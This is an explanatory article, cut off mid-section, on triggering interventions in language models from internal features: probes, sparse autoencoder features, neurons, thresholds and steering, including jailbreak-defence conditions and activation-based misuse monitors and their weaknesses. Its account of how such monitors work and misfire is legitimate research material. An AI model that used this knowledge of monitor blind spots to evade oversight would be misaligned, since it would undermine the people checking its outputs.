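# Feature-triggered intervention in language model generation

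## What it means to trigger on a feature instead of a token

Feature-triggered intervention is a method of controlling a language model while it writes. A program monitors the numbers that the model computes internally and intervenes when a chosen pattern in them becomes strong enough. It may change the odds of the next word, write a word itself, alter the internal numbers or end the response. Most controls on language models work on text instead, by banning certain words, stopping at a given string or having a second model check the output. An internal pattern is often present before the words are, so the program can act earlier. However, somebody has to find out what the pattern stands for, and can get it wrong, whereas anyone can read a word.

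### One step of generation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first turns each token in the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Within each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and the other part, the MLP, works on each position separately.

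Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole text so far. The model predicts the next token from that position alone, which makes it the natural place to measure a feature.

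After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a final matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. A sampler draws one token from this distribution, which after "Once upon a" will very likely be " time". The system appends that token to the text, and the loop begins again with the longer text as input.

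As *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) explains, the model stores the vectors that attention computed for earlier tokens (the keys and values) and reuses them instead of recomputing them at each step. Future predictions depend on the past only through that store, so a change to it at one step carries over into every later one.

### Activations, features and ways to move them

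Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers for each token, including those in the residual stream. A single activation seldom means much to a person. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to occur with some concept or behaviour. It can be one neuron, a direction (a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream), or a unit in a second network that researchers train to find features.

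The simplest way to detect a property is with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. This may not matter much for detection, but it matters a good deal to anyone who plans to change the model's behaviour by intervening on the same pattern.

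A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from no labels at all. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024 by a company that works on the internals of AI models, gives a compact recipe. Goodfire took the residual stream x at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B and trained a small network to rebuild it by way of a much wider hidden layer h:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

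Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of h. The penalty pushes most entries of h to zero, so only a few units are active on any one token, and people can often make sense of those few. Training doesn't label the units, so Goodfire collected passages on which each unit was active, at high and low strengths, and had Anthropic's model Claude work out what the passages had in common. The labels were worst for some of the most influential units, which tend to be active on punctuation and special tokens. For these, Claude described the token but missed the information about the context that the model had stored there. A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis about the feature, and anything that relies on the label may be wrong if the label is.

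Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's activations during generation to push its behaviour in one direction. In a typical example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes the average activation on items marked "derail", subtracts the average on the other items, and scales the result to unit length. During generation, it multiplies this vector by α and adds it to the residual stream at layer 40 at every token position. A larger α pushes harder, a negative α pushes the other way, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control.

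Clamping makes the same sort of push through an SAE, by setting one unit of h to a fixed value during generation. The SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so Goodfire kept the leftover error, changed the chosen unit, decoded, and added the error back before running the remaining layers. This preserved whatever the SAE had failed to capture. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes clamping a feature for "would have" and similar hypothetical phrases to a high value, which filled a continuation of "Photosynthesis is characterized by" with conditionals. Goodfire found that some features responded reliably to intervention, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing.

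### Controls that work on text

The bluntest control is a fixed logit bias, which adds a constant to the logits of user-chosen tokens at every step. OpenAI has offered this with values from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which effectively forces it. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against all the others by e^b, so even a small bias can have a large effect. In OpenAI's example, the goal is to make the word "microwave" appear more often on a recipe site. A bias of 1 (odds times 2.7) often failed to produce the word, 10 (odds times about 22,000) produced it too often, and 5 (odds times about 150) was about right.

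The same help page shows that a bias has little to do with meaning. Removing "time" after "Once upon a" takes two bans, because "time" and " time" with a leading space are different tokens. The model then continues with the first line of Poe's *The Raven*. Banning "pot" from a recipe may produce "saucepan" instead. That is fine for a cook without a pot, but someone trying to keep a subject out of a conversation would still get the subject in different words. The bias is also the same at every step, whatever the text is about.

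Stop strings end the response when the output contains an exact sequence of characters. OpenAI's interface accepts up to four and omits the matched string from the returned text. Stop strings are precise and take little compute to check, but they don't match paraphrases.

Support for logit bias and stop sequences has been declining in newer models. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts lists logit bias as unsupported by reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 rejects the stop parameter with an error.

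Grammar-constrained decoding is stricter. The user supplies a formal grammar, such as the rules of a data format, and at each step a parser works out which tokens the grammar allows next. In *XGrammar-2* (2026), as in most such systems, the engine sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability. This is the only text-based control that comes with a guarantee. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee to completed outputs, which obey the grammar if the engine is exact. The output may still never complete, or may be wrong. Inside a free-text field, the grammar allows nearly the whole vocabulary, so it also allows false or dangerous sentences.

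Judging meaning requires a classifier that reads the output. Older moderation systems wait for the full response, while newer ones check it as it streams. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) scores each new token and stops the response once k tokens have been scored as harmful. A lower k catches more harmful text but also interrupts more harmless text. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence instead. On unsafe responses, between 4.7% and 26.7% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, had already been generated when it gave its first unsafe verdict. Compared with waiting for the full response, this avoided between 64 and 451 tokens of unwanted text per response on average.

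The standard for a timely alarm in this line of work is loose. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) classifies the first alarm on each unsafe response as on time, late or missed, and counts it as on time if it comes at or before the last token of the unsafe passage. A monitor can therefore be on time even if it waits until the passage is nearly over. The paper also requires two unsafe predictions in a row before an alarm, which reduces stray alarms but delays detection by at least one token.

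### Signal, rule and action

Feature-triggered control replaces the text with a reading from inside the model. The general form is short:

At step t, read a signal s from layer l. If s passes the threshold θ, apply the action. Otherwise leave the step alone.

The signal is a number, such as the output of a probe, the size of the activations along some direction, or the value of one SAE unit. The signal and a threshold rule together make up the trigger, which fires when the signal rises above the threshold θ or, for some triggers, drops below it. The action is what the system does next. It can change the logits to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, write a forced token into the output in place of a sampled one, steer or clamp the activations, or stop. Keeping these parts separate is useful because each can fail on its own. A trigger with a sound signal but a badly placed threshold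 will misfire, meaning that it fires when it should not or fails to fire when it should. Even when the trigger fires at the right moment, the action can ruin the sentence.

Ordinary activation steering changes the model's activations at every step, whether or not the change is needed. A conditional system intervenes only when its trigger fires, so it leaves most of the output exactly as the model would have written it, provided the trigger rarely fires on ordinary text.

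At each step, the model takes in the latest token and runs layers 1 to l, which produces the signal. The remaining layers then run and produce the logits, from which the sampler draws the next token. A program that reads the signal at layer l can therefore intervene before that token is drawn. It can change the residual stream at layer l and let the later layers work with the change, alter the logits, or discard the logits and write a token of its own. An earlier l leaves more layers to act on a change to the stream, while a reading from the last layer leaves only the logits to edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* placed its vector at layer 40 partly because a probe was accurate there and partly because half the network remained for the vector to act on.

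An output filter can check a token only after the sampler has chosen it. A service can keep unwanted text from the user by holding output back until the filter has passed it, but by then the model has already taken the unwanted words as input and is continuing from them.

A feature trigger can act earlier than a token trigger only if the feature predicts what the model will write. A unit that responds to the word "whale" in the text becomes active only after the model has written "whale", so a trigger on it is no earlier than a string match. An earlier trigger needs a feature that tracks where the response is heading, and there is some evidence that models carry such information. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering vectors made from activations at different points in the text. Activations at the last token of a prompt that called for the behaviour, before the answer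 began, gave the strongest steering, while activations from answer text alone gave weak steering. The model's state just before the first word of the answer apparently holds the instruction in a form close to execution.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews a different sort of evidence, from the logit lens. This technique applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as though it were the last, to see which tokens that layer already scores highly. Researchers have used it and a refined version to recover facts from a model's middle layers that the model was explicitly told not to reveal, including information that does not appear in the final scores. Neither result measures how many tokens of warning a trigger would get.

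### Goodfire's conditional interface

Feature-triggered intervention was once available in a commercial product. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that gave developers access to SAE features in two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Users could search for features by description and turn them up or down. They could also make one feature depend on another.

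In the worked example in Goodfire's documentation, the developer searches for a feature labelled "whales" and a few labelled "talk like a pirate", then writes a condition that sets the first pirate feature to 0.4 when the whale feature is above 0.75. The model should then answer as a pirate when asked about whales and as usual otherwise. The signal is the whale feature's activation, the threshold is 0.75 and the action is a feature edit.

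Three functions covered the possible actions. `set_when` changed other features, as in the pirate case. `abort_when` stopped generation and raised an error for the developer's program to catch. `handle_when` ran any function the developer wrote and passed it information about the current state of the generation.

To set a condition, a developer could compare a feature, or a group of features, with a number or another feature, using the six standard comparison operators, and could join comparisons with AND and OR. Comparing two features avoids the need to choose an absolute number. A helper called AutoConditional took a description such as "when the model talks about whales and penguins" and picked the features and thresholds. Goodfire's *Quickstart* has a second example, in which pirate talk switches on joke features, and then shows how to abort the response when the pirate features pass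 0.75.

Goodfire's serious use for conditional intervention was defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. A condition would detect a jailbreak pattern and turn up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tried this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak tests, and reported drastically better resistance without reducing performance or increasing latency or price. The condition is useful because turning up the refusal feature permanently would presumably disrupt harmless conversations too.

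The interface could not guarantee that the whale feature stays under 0.75 in text that isn't about whales. Developers had to check this themselves, and the documentation recommended testing conditions thoroughly. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated both its SAE demo interface and the API.

### Earlier methods without a threshold

Guiding each step with a classifier is an older idea. PPLM, a system that Dathathri and colleagues released at the end of 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020, came in two versions. One read the model's own activations. Its single-layer classifier took GPT-2's hidden states, averaged over the tokens so far, and estimated whether the text had the desired attribute, such as positive sentiment. The other used a list of topic words and looked only at the probabilities GPT-2 gave them. Both versions computed a small change to the stored keys and values that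 would raise the attribute's score, made that change (3 to 10 times per token), and then sampled. Human judges found 46.9% of PPLM's passages on topic, compared with 11.1% of plain GPT-2's. Because the procedure alone drifted into unnatural text that scored well on the classifier, the researchers added two terms that tied the output to what GPT-2 would have written without it.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, went the other way and used a separate classifier on the raw text. It needed nothing from the model but its logits. For each of the 200 likeliest next tokens, the classifier estimated the chance that the finished text would have attribute a if that token came next, and the system multiplied the two probabilities:

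P(x_i | x_1…x_{i−1}, a) ∝ P(a | x_1…x_i) · P(x_i | x_1…x_{i−1})

FUDGE is thus an exception to the rule that text classifiers act too late, since it tests candidate tokens before the sampler draws one. Its comparison with PPLM was also early evidence that reading a model's internals can fail. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of its attempts to complete rhymed couplets in the style of Shakespeare's sonnets, while PPLM never succeeded. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspected that this information was hard to extract from the last hidden layer.

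Testing many candidates is slow. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) removes most of the delay by adding a second output layer to the language model. This layer uses the same internal vectors as the original one and rates every possible next token as acceptable or not in a single pass. The system then multiplies the model's probabilities by these ratings, raised to an adjustable power. On prompts from a set of toxic comments, an independent classifier rated 90% of Director's replies safe, against 61% for the unmodified model and 63% for FUDGE. Director took 0.32 seconds per example, while FUDGE took 1.99. The researchers used their own version of FUDGE, which rescored 10 candidates per step instead of 200. Part of Director's lead also came from training the whole network together with the new layer. With the language model frozen, 78% of its replies were rated safe.

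PPLM, FUDGE and Director all have an adjustable intervention strength, or could easily have one, but none has a threshold for intervening. They adjust every token, including the great majority where nothing is wrong. Later systems intervene only when a condition is met. As *GAPS* (2026) describes it, conditional activation steering intervenes only when the current activations align with a stored condition direction. SafeSwitch similarly uses a probe to determine whether to change the next-token scores.

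## The signal: which internal features can serve as triggers

A trigger needs a single number, but at each layer a model produces a vector of several thousand activations for every token. The usual way to reduce the vector to a number is a dot product, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The methods below differ mainly in where the weights come from. That determines how much labelled data developers need and how much reason they have to believe that a high number means what they think it means.

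### Directions and probes

The simplest source of weights is a difference of means, the subtraction that *From Behavior to Mechanism* used to make its steering vector. Here the positive examples are passages that contain some concept, and the negative ones are passages that don't. The signal s is the dot product of the resulting weights w with the activations x at one layer:

w = mean(x over positive examples) − mean(x over negative examples), s = x · w

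A linear probe has the same form, but a training procedure finds the weights. It turns the dot product into a probability p and adjusts w until p matches the labels y (1 for positive examples, 0 for negative ones) as closely as possible:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x · w)), loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Both methods need only a small number of labelled examples, which a language model can write. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive ones for less than $0.00006 each, so the data for a concept cost under a cent. However, each label applied to every token in a passage, so in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, the words "the" and "of" also counted as positive examples. Averaging removes much of this noise, but the training data do not indicate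 which word should set off the trigger.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also used synthetic text to train their probes, which detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes generalized well to varied real-world data. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They need so little because the monitored model has already computed the activations. If the activation vector has 4,096 entries, a linear signal takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion to produce that token.

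A linear signal, which is a weighted sum of activations, cannot detect some conditions. Suppose one activation is +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, and another activation does the same for the verb. Subject and verb agree when the two activations have the same sign. No weighted sum can separate agreement from disagreement, because any such sum has the same average over the two agreeing cases as over the two disagreeing ones. The product of the two activations can separate them, because it is +1 when subject and verb agree and −1 when they disagree.

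A small neural probe can learn products and other combinations by putting a hidden layer between the activations and the output:

s = v · ReLU(W x + b) + c

A probe with 64 hidden units takes about 64 times as much computation as a linear probe, which is still very little. But it has many more weights, so it needs more examples and can more easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a middle course. They prove that if two models give identical outputs, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A good type of probe should therefore work equally well after such a change of coordinates. The only probe families of fixed size that meet this requirement are polynomials up to a given degree, and linear probes are the case of degree 1. A full polynomial of degree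 2 over 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million coefficients, so they use a cheaper version that multiplies two linear signals and adds a third:

s = α (x · v₁ + b₁)(x · v₂ + b₂) + (x · u + c)

On a task about agreement between tokens, a product of this kind beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect classifier gives 100%. Lee and Kondor also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for the second model. This is useful for running probes in production because a probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it was trained on.

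### SAE features and neurons

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of ready-made signals. The value of one feature is

s = σ(x · w_enc + b_enc)

where w_enc is the feature's row of the encoder matrix, b_enc is its bias and σ is the non-linearity. Wu and colleagues took their SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. These use JumpReLU, which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned cutoff. Such a feature comes with a threshold of its own, but training chose that threshold to help the SAE rebuild activations, and a sensible alarm level may be much higher.

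Monitoring a single SAE feature takes one dot product, the same as a linear probe, because the program can ignore the rest of the SAE. TopK SAEs are an exception because they keep only the largest few values, so the program must compute all of them. For an SAE with 16,000 features and a vector of 4,096 activations, computing them all takes about 65 million multiplications per token, still under 1% of the work of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training an SAE requires no labels, but finding the right feature in it requires either searching through automatic labels or comparing candidates on labelled examples.

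The model's own neurons need no second network at all. In most recent models, a neuron in the MLP multiplies two dot products, after passing the first through a smooth version of ReLU known as SiLU:

s = SiLU(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up)

Here x is the input to the MLP. The model already computes s, so a trigger can use it without computing it again. The value can be positive or negative, and the two signs, or poles, can be associated with different things. A trigger on a neuron must therefore specify both sign and size.

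### Layer, position and pooling

The best layer can't be known in advance, so the usual procedure is to build the signal at several layers and compare them on held-out examples. The best layer can also depend on the method. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, Wu and colleagues found that the average AUROC for the difference of means fell from 0.955 at layer 20 to 0.921 at layer 31, while the linear probe's rose slightly, from 0.933 to 0.942. When differences are this small and the action is an edit to the activations, an earlier layer is the better choice even if it is a point or two less accurate, because more layers remain to process the change.

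A program can take one reading at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, or a new one at each token the model writes. SafeSwitch uses a probe in two stages. The latest position has access to the whole text so far, but the vector there may not contain all of that information, because it has a fixed size and training rewarded the model for bringing forward whatever helps it predict the text to come. For example, a password from 300 tokens ago may be obvious in the activations where it appeared and faint in those at the current position.

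Pooling solves this by combining the scores s₁ … s_n from many positions:

mean: S = (s₁ + … + s_n) / n
maximum: S = max(s₁, …, s_n)
weighted: S = a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n, with a_i = exp(x_i · q) / Σ_j exp(x_j · q)

In the weighted version, training also finds the vector q, which determines how much each position counts. A last-token probe is the special case in which the final position has all the weight, so a probe that can weight positions freely can express everything a last-token probe can, and more. The two probes differ most when the evidence is local or when the decision depends on two distant passages together.

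Pooling also has drawbacks. One token with a score of 10 among 199 zeros gives a mean of only 0.05. The maximum preserves the score of 10, but it makes false positives more likely as the response gets longer. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless response of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one. A pooled score may also stay high long after the concept has passed, so it suits a decision about the whole response, such as whether to stop it, better than a decision about the next word.

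### Detecting a property and causing it

The best weights for detecting a concept can be the wrong ones for producing it, as a made-up case with two activations shows. Suppose that a concept of strength c raises the first activation only, while some unrelated noise n affects both:

x₁ = c + n, x₂ = n

The ideal detector is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1), because the noise cancels and leaves c. A well-trained probe will learn these weights. But the model represents the concept by raising x₁ alone, which matches the difference of means, (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to the activations would also lower x₂, which is unrelated to the concept. A similar effect may explain why, in AXBENCH, the linear probe matched the difference of means at detection but did much worse at steering.

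SAE features show the same split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track the model's most recent input, from output features, which affect what it writes next. They give each feature two scores, both of which start from the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream when active. The logit lens converts this vector into a list of the 20 tokens it most promotes.

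The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and turn the feature up sharply. They then take the list's best-placed token in the model's predictions, with rank r and probability p, and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without.

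Feature 9508 in layer 8 of one Gemma-2 model activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Turning it up made the model write "school school school" rather than "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It mainly promotes forms of "hair", and at a moderate setting the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

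Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those few had odd effects when used for steering, such as one whose top token was "contact" but which made the model write "lenses".

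A feature with a low input score may still be useful as a trigger. The "hair" feature doesn't activate most strongly on the word "hair", but it raises the odds of that word, so it is presumably active just before the word appears. A trigger on it could fire before the model writes the word, whereas a trigger on the "primary" feature would always fire one token late. Arad and colleagues tested their features for steering, not as triggers, so the reliability of such a trigger is still unknown.

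Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, identify the two roles from the weights alone, without running text through the model. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it becomes active, and decoder weights, which it adds to the residual stream. Comparing the encoder weights with the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) shows which tokens activate the feature. Passing the decoder weights through the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes.

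In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features match clear groups of input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the layers. Features that match clear groups of output tokens are almost absent at the start and make up over half of the last layer. In Gemma 2, the shares of both kinds follow a similar pattern, high at both ends of the network and lower in the middle, partly because Gemma uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In such a model, the decoder weights of the "primary" feature favour "primary" even though turning the feature up doesn't produce the word, so an intervention is needed to tell whether a feature detects input tokens or promotes output tokens.

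Liu and Deng intervened in the opposite direction, by switching features off. In each layer they tested, they switched off 100 of the features with clear output tokens, each on the text where it was most active, and compared each one with a feature of similar size that had no clear output tokens. The feature with clear output tokens had the larger effect on its top token's logit in 88% to 100% of the pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

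The token measures cover only a minority of features. In the Gemma models, about a quarter passed the test for clear output tokens. Some of the others affect attention by changing which earlier tokens the current position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. These features are most common in the middle layers, which may be why Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds there. An automatic label based on the texts that activate such a feature would not describe its effect on attention.

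A developer should therefore choose the trigger and the action on different evidence. The trigger should be the feature that best separates labelled text, and the action should change whatever has the largest measured effect on the output. Goodfire's conditions already allowed this, because a developer could test one feature and edit another.

### SAE features against plain probes

AXBENCH is the broadest comparison of these signals as detectors. It covers 500 concepts at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The test set includes hard negatives, which are passages that use a related word in a different sense. The F1 columns below are for layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of passages containing the concept that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1.

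| Detector | Average AUROC | F1, half of passages positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.675 |
| Language model judging the text | 0.929 | 0.854 | 0.444 |
| SAE feature, picked with labelled examples | 0.917 | not given | not given |
| Word counts with a simple classifier | 0.914 | 0.881 | 0.529 |
| SAE feature, picked by its label | 0.695 | 0.765 | 0.281 |

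SAE features did badly when Wu and colleagues chose them by label. Using the same 144 examples to choose the feature closed about nine tenths of the gap to the difference of means. So the SAEs mostly did contain a good detector, but choosing by label missed it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns. A mismatch between SAE and model seems unlikely to be the main cause. The smaller model's SAEs came from its base version and not the chat version under test, but the label-picked features did even worse on the larger model, which had no such mismatch.

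If a developer needs labelled examples to find the right SAE feature, simple subtraction using the same examples would give a slightly better detector. In that case, SAEs are most useful for exploration, when nobody yet knows which concept to look for.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, counting words did nearly as well as reading activations, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot in the text, or that GPT-4o-mini's writing contained telltale wording. The internal signals have a clear advantage only when positives are rare, as they normally are for a trigger. Second, the scores apply to whole passages, so a good score does not show that the signal rises at the right word. This is true whether the paper took the maximum over tokens, as its method section describes, or the mean, as its results section describes.

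Shone and Dunlap (2026) later tested neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Without training a classifier, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and the tokens they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Label-free detection did better in this study than it had with SAE features in AXBENCH, though on different data.

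### The dispute over what neurons mean

A developer can pick a trigger by its label only if units inside the model have one meaning each. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to have several. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that this was a mistake. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He found that neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures had usually picked up related meanings during training. For example, one that began by detecting "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

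In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

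Others thought the essay's conclusions were too strong. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog thezvi that the most quoted contrast, between 90% now and 1.7% in Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, compares different models, since the older figure was for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. With current tools, Cammarata finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, which is still a very large improvement.

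If Cammarata is right, a developer could search a catalogue of neurons, pick one by its description and use it as a trigger without any training data. The threshold would need to be high, because Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations. A high threshold excludes the weak responses to other subjects but also misses faint or indirect references to the Titanic.

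If the sceptics are right, a label describes only part of what activates a neuron, and the rest will cause unexplained false alarms. The developer would then need to test every candidate on labelled text that includes near misses. The 95% figure doesn't settle this, because it is easier to tell a topic from random text than from a similar topic, such as the Titanic from another shipwreck.

Even a neuron with one clear meaning can make a poor trigger, because that meaning may not be the one the developer wants. The image-model neuron that started the argument responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's explanation is that it detects V shapes. That may well be correct, but a trigger that used it to detect cars would also fire on cats. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar case in a language model. One neuron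 adds the token "John" both when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its output has a single meaning, and its automatic label, which describes when it activates, doesn't mention John. A trigger that used this neuron to detect password cracking would also fire on the question about the Gospel.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron with an innocent meaning could be part of something dangerous in combination with another. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, gives some reason to think that combinations matter more as models grow. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%,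 but their number rose about twentyfold. Cammarata, too, expects a broad concept such as deception to break down into smaller mechanisms. A trigger for such a concept would have to combine many neurons, and finding their weights would take labelled examples, as it does for a probe.

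## The rule: thresholds, memory and feedback

The simplest rule compares the current token's signal with a fixed threshold, but a rule can also scale the action, combine several signals or take earlier tokens into account. These choices largely determine how often a trigger misfires. They matter even more once the action starts to change the text, because the action then affects every later signal.

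### Hard and graded thresholds

For activation steering, *GAPS* writes hard and graded rules as one formula:

h_t ← h_t + α · g(h_t) · v

Here h_t is the vector of activations at step t, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses a hard threshold, so g is 1 when the signal passes θ and 0 otherwise. With a graded rule, g can also take any value in between. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) uses the output of a probe as g, so an output of 0.3 gives 30% of the full steering strength. Both methods recompute g at every token.

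A hard threshold applies the same intervention whether the signal is just above θ or far above it, so a tiny change in the activations can switch the full intervention on. A graded rule avoids this jump by scaling the intervention with the signal, but a probe's output is hardly ever exactly zero, so the rule intervenes slightly at nearly every token, even in harmless text.

In practice, neither the hard gate nor the graded one has a clear advantage. *GAPS* compared them on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, limiting each method's strength so that the model lost little general ability. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.70% with the hard gate and 3.52% with the graded one. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the hard gate did better, reducing the rate from 6.42% to 3.56%, compared with 4.06% for the graded one.

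A developer can set a hard threshold θ by running the trigger over harmless text and choosing a value that only an acceptable share of tokens exceeds. That value is valid only for text similar to the sample, and the acceptable share depends on how many tokens the trigger will process.

### Combining signals

Joining two conditions with AND reduces false alarms but increases misses, and OR does the reverse. Suppose two triggers each fire on 5% of harmless responses and 90% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to fire gives false alarms on 0.25% of harmless responses and catches 81% of harmful ones. Requiring only one raises these figures to 9.75% and 99%. With real triggers, AND prevents fewer false alarms than this, because the same harmless text often sets off both. A history of chemical warfare, for example, could set off one trigger for chemistry and another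 for violence.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) builds a monitor entirely out of such rules. A small recurrent network reads the outputs of the model's attention layers and estimates, for each token, which of 23 "cognitive elements" are present. These include making a threat, discussing taxation and telling somebody to click on something. The rule for tax scams requires a threat AND the topic of taxation. The rule for phishing requires creating content AND at least one of telling somebody to click, asking for something or dealing with personal information. Developers can change a rule without retraining the network, and when a rule fires they can see which elements caused it.

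Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, using 500 harmless conversations about closely related subjects for each. With Mistral-7B, it flagged between 0% and 2% of them. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse, using the same model's activations, flagged 7% on average and 35% in the phishing category. But GAVEL flagged 8.8% of everyday conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. This is surprising, since everyday conversations should be easier to tell apart from misuse than conversations on related subjects. Possibly this is because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the harmless test conversations, which may therefore resemble the training text more than the UltraChat conversations do.

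GAVEL also shows that whether a combination is present depends on the time window. An element counts as present if it has appeared at any token in the window, which in the experiments was normally the whole conversation. This suits a scam that develops over many turns, with the tax talk in one message and the threat in another. But in a long harmless conversation, a question about tax and an unrelated threat in a piece of fiction would satisfy the same rule.

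### Counts, running sums and triggers that stay on

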